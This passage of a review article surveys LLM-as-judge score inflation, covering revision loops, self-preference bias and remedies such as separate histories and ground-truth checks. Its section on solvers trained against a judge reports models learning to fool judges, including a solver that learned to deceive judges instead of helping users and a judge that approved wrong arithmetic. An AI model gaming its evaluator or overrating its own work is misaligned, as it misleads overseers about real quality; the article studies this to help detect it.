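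When GPT-3.5 filled both roles, the judge and the human raters scored the original essays similarly. The judge's scores then rose well above the raters' scores and stayed high, while the raters' scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

In one essay, a student recalls failing to lead a school choral speaking team. The judge scored its first four versions as follows.

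| Criterion | Original | First revision | Second revision | Third revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Depth | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Details | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Originality | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Conventions | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The second revision changed some words in the opening paragraph, such as "heavy rain" to "torrential rain", and added two sentences about leadership at the end. These small changes raised the depth score from 7 to 9. The third revision was identical to the second, yet the score for details fell from 9 to 7.

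The conversation history seems to have caused most of the score inflation, perhaps because it showed that the author had followed the judge's advice. When GPT-3.5 scored each version without the earlier drafts and feedback, its scores were close to the human ones.

Pan and colleagues also varied how much of the history each role saw, one earlier round or three. The judge's scores were clearly inflated when the author and the judge saw the same number of rounds, especially when both saw three. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap between the judge's scores and the raters' was not statistically significant. But each condition had only 23 essays, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate gap.

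GPT-4 also inflated the scores of its own revisions, but by less, and the human scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are now long out of date. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) ran a similar loop with a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B, which reviewed and edited 984 conference papers for ten rounds. When only superficial edits were allowed, 36% of the papers ended with a higher score and 22% with a lower one. When the model re-reviewed the unedited papers, 27% scored higher and 28% lower, so most of the increases could have happened by chance. Nobody rated the edited papers by hand, so it is unclear whether the remaining gain reflects better writing.

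### What an outside check reveals

Two readers can reasonably disagree about the depth of an essay, so part of the gap between a judge and human raters may be a difference in taste. In reasoning tasks such as mathematics and code, a reference answer or hidden tests can measure the gap directly, though a program can also exploit weak tests.

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models revise translations, short texts and solutions to mathematics problems for ten rounds, keeping a revision only if the model's own score for it improved. One Yoruba sentence was about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do, but GPT-4's translation was about rats that had developed diabetes. Over two revisions, GPT-4's score for its translation rose from −11 to 0, the highest possible. The meaning was still reversed, and the human score was −11 at both the start and the end. The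 models also increasingly overrated their mathematics solutions over the rounds.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that selection alone can produce a large gap between how many programs a judge accepts and how many are correct. A small Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them. Without selection, the share of programs the judge accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. When the judge could choose from all 16, the gap was 59 points, while the share of correct programs rose only from 27% to 29%.

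The size of the gap depends on how many answers are wrong. If a share *a* of the answers is correct, and the judge rejects a share *f* of the correct answers and accepts a share *m* of the wrong ones, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − *a*) · *m* − *a* · *f*.

This difference can be at most 1 − *a*, so the score can be inflated by up to 10 points for a solver that is right 90% of the time and by up to 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time.

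### Judges that prefer their own answers

A model that judges its own work may repeat the mistake it made while solving. For example, if it wrongly treats 91 as prime in a solution, it may do so again when it checks the step and miss the error. A judge may also favour its own answers because their style is familiar. Self-preference, the tendency of a model to choose its own answers, is not always a fault, since a strong model's answers are often better than the alternatives.

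Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated deserved from harmful self-preference using mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks with known answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer errors but were generally more likely to prefer their own answers when those were wrong. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency.

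These figures do not show that a judge prefers a wrong answer because the judge wrote it, since a model that got a problem wrong may be unable to recognize the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54%, compared with 34% for other models' wrong answers, but this comparison covered only 20 problems. Llama 3.3 70B slightly favoured the other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons in several subjects, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. Reasoning before the verdict had inconsistent effects and sometimes increased self-preference in Qwen models.

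If these results hold for revision, a different judge of similar ability may miss the same error because it cannot solve the problem either.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared answers of nearly equal quality, so that a fair judge would have no reason to prefer its own. Some of the 20 models they tested could easily tell good answers from bad ones but still favoured their own. Comparing answers on several separate qualities, rather than overall, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. But two language models judged which answers were equally good, and the test included everyday questions such as how to clean a showerhead. Comparing separate qualities may work less well for a proof, where a single error can matter more than every other quality.

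### Solvers trained against a judge

Training against a judge's score applies much more pressure than a few rounds of revision. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K problems, rewarding them only with the score of a judge that could not see the correct answers. The table shows percentages on new problems before and after 150 training steps.

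| Solver | Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 3B | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 7B | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78 → 99 | 61 → 43 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 3B | 69 → 90 | 61 → 59 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 7B | 66 → 78 | 61 → 61 |

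Larger judges were harder to mislead, but even the largest accepted more answers without any gain in accuracy. It accepted one solution that gave the total of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger solver's accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The smaller solver showed no clear gain with this reward either, so its lack of progress can't be due only to the judge.

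Solvers can also learn to mislead a judge that reasons before it gives a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained solvers on general requests, using small judges that had learned to imitate a larger one. With small judges that gave a score immediately, the solvers earned nearly full marks in training, but the scores from the larger judge eventually fell. With small judges that had learned to reason like the larger judge, the scores from the larger judge rose too. But when the researchers read the answers of a solver based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it had learned to mislead the judges instead of helping the user. Its answers also beat those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a separate creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. Rewriting the larger judge's instructions to warn against this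 deception did not solve the problem.

### Remedies and their evidence

The easiest remedy is to keep the solver's and judge's histories separate. Pan and colleagues' results support this, since GPT-3.5 agreed with the human raters when it saw each essay alone. The reviewer in *Review Arcade* also saw only the current version of each paper, and its scores rose only slightly. However, a judge without the history cannot check whether the solver has dealt with earlier complaints, and it may raise new ones in every round.

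Using a judge from another model family helps less. Zhou trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to produce GSM8K answers that it would accept, with instructions that kept it from showing its working. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Other judges then assessed the same answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Correct answers accepted, after |
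|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the solver itself) | 65% | 91% | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% | 64% |

Llama accepted the fewest wrong answers, but it also rejected a third of the correct ones, so it barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. Requiring three judges to agree had much the same effect. When Zhou used this agreement as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

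A second judge kept out of the loop can expose inflation if its scores fail to rise with the first judge's, but a rise in both scores is weaker evidence that quality improved. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), a system that revises research papers, the loop's own reviewer scored the original papers at 5.37 on average and the best revision of each at 6.53. Choosing the best revision inflates the second average through luck alone, but a separate reviewer also scored the revised papers higher. This is encouraging but does not prove that the papers improved, because a judge outside the loop can be misled too. In Zhou's experiment with three judges, a fourth judge not used in training accepted 56% of the wrong answers before training and 85% afterwards. The larger judge in the study by Liu and colleagues was also misled.

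Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge write its own answer before assessing the solver's. When told only to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but answering first cut this to 1.2%. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its rate of false acceptances cannot exceed its own error rate. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the solver, which was not allowed to reason at length, solved only about 20%, so it would be simpler to use the judge's answer. On the programming problems, answering first reduced the gap for a judge with 8 billion parameters from 38 points to 23. It increased the gap for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge from 59 to 64, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

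Occasional checks against ground truth are the most reliable way to detect inflation, because they don't depend on another judge's opinion. These checks can be small. If 80 of 100 randomly chosen accepted answers are correct, the true share is probably between 72% and 88%. Hegazy and colleagues' stopping rule uses labelled runs of this kind to limit wrong acceptances even when the solver adapts to the judge. The checked problems must stay out of the loop, because if developers repeatedly use the same few problems to choose between prompts or judges, the results on them will become inflated too, as they did with the 16 reused tasks.
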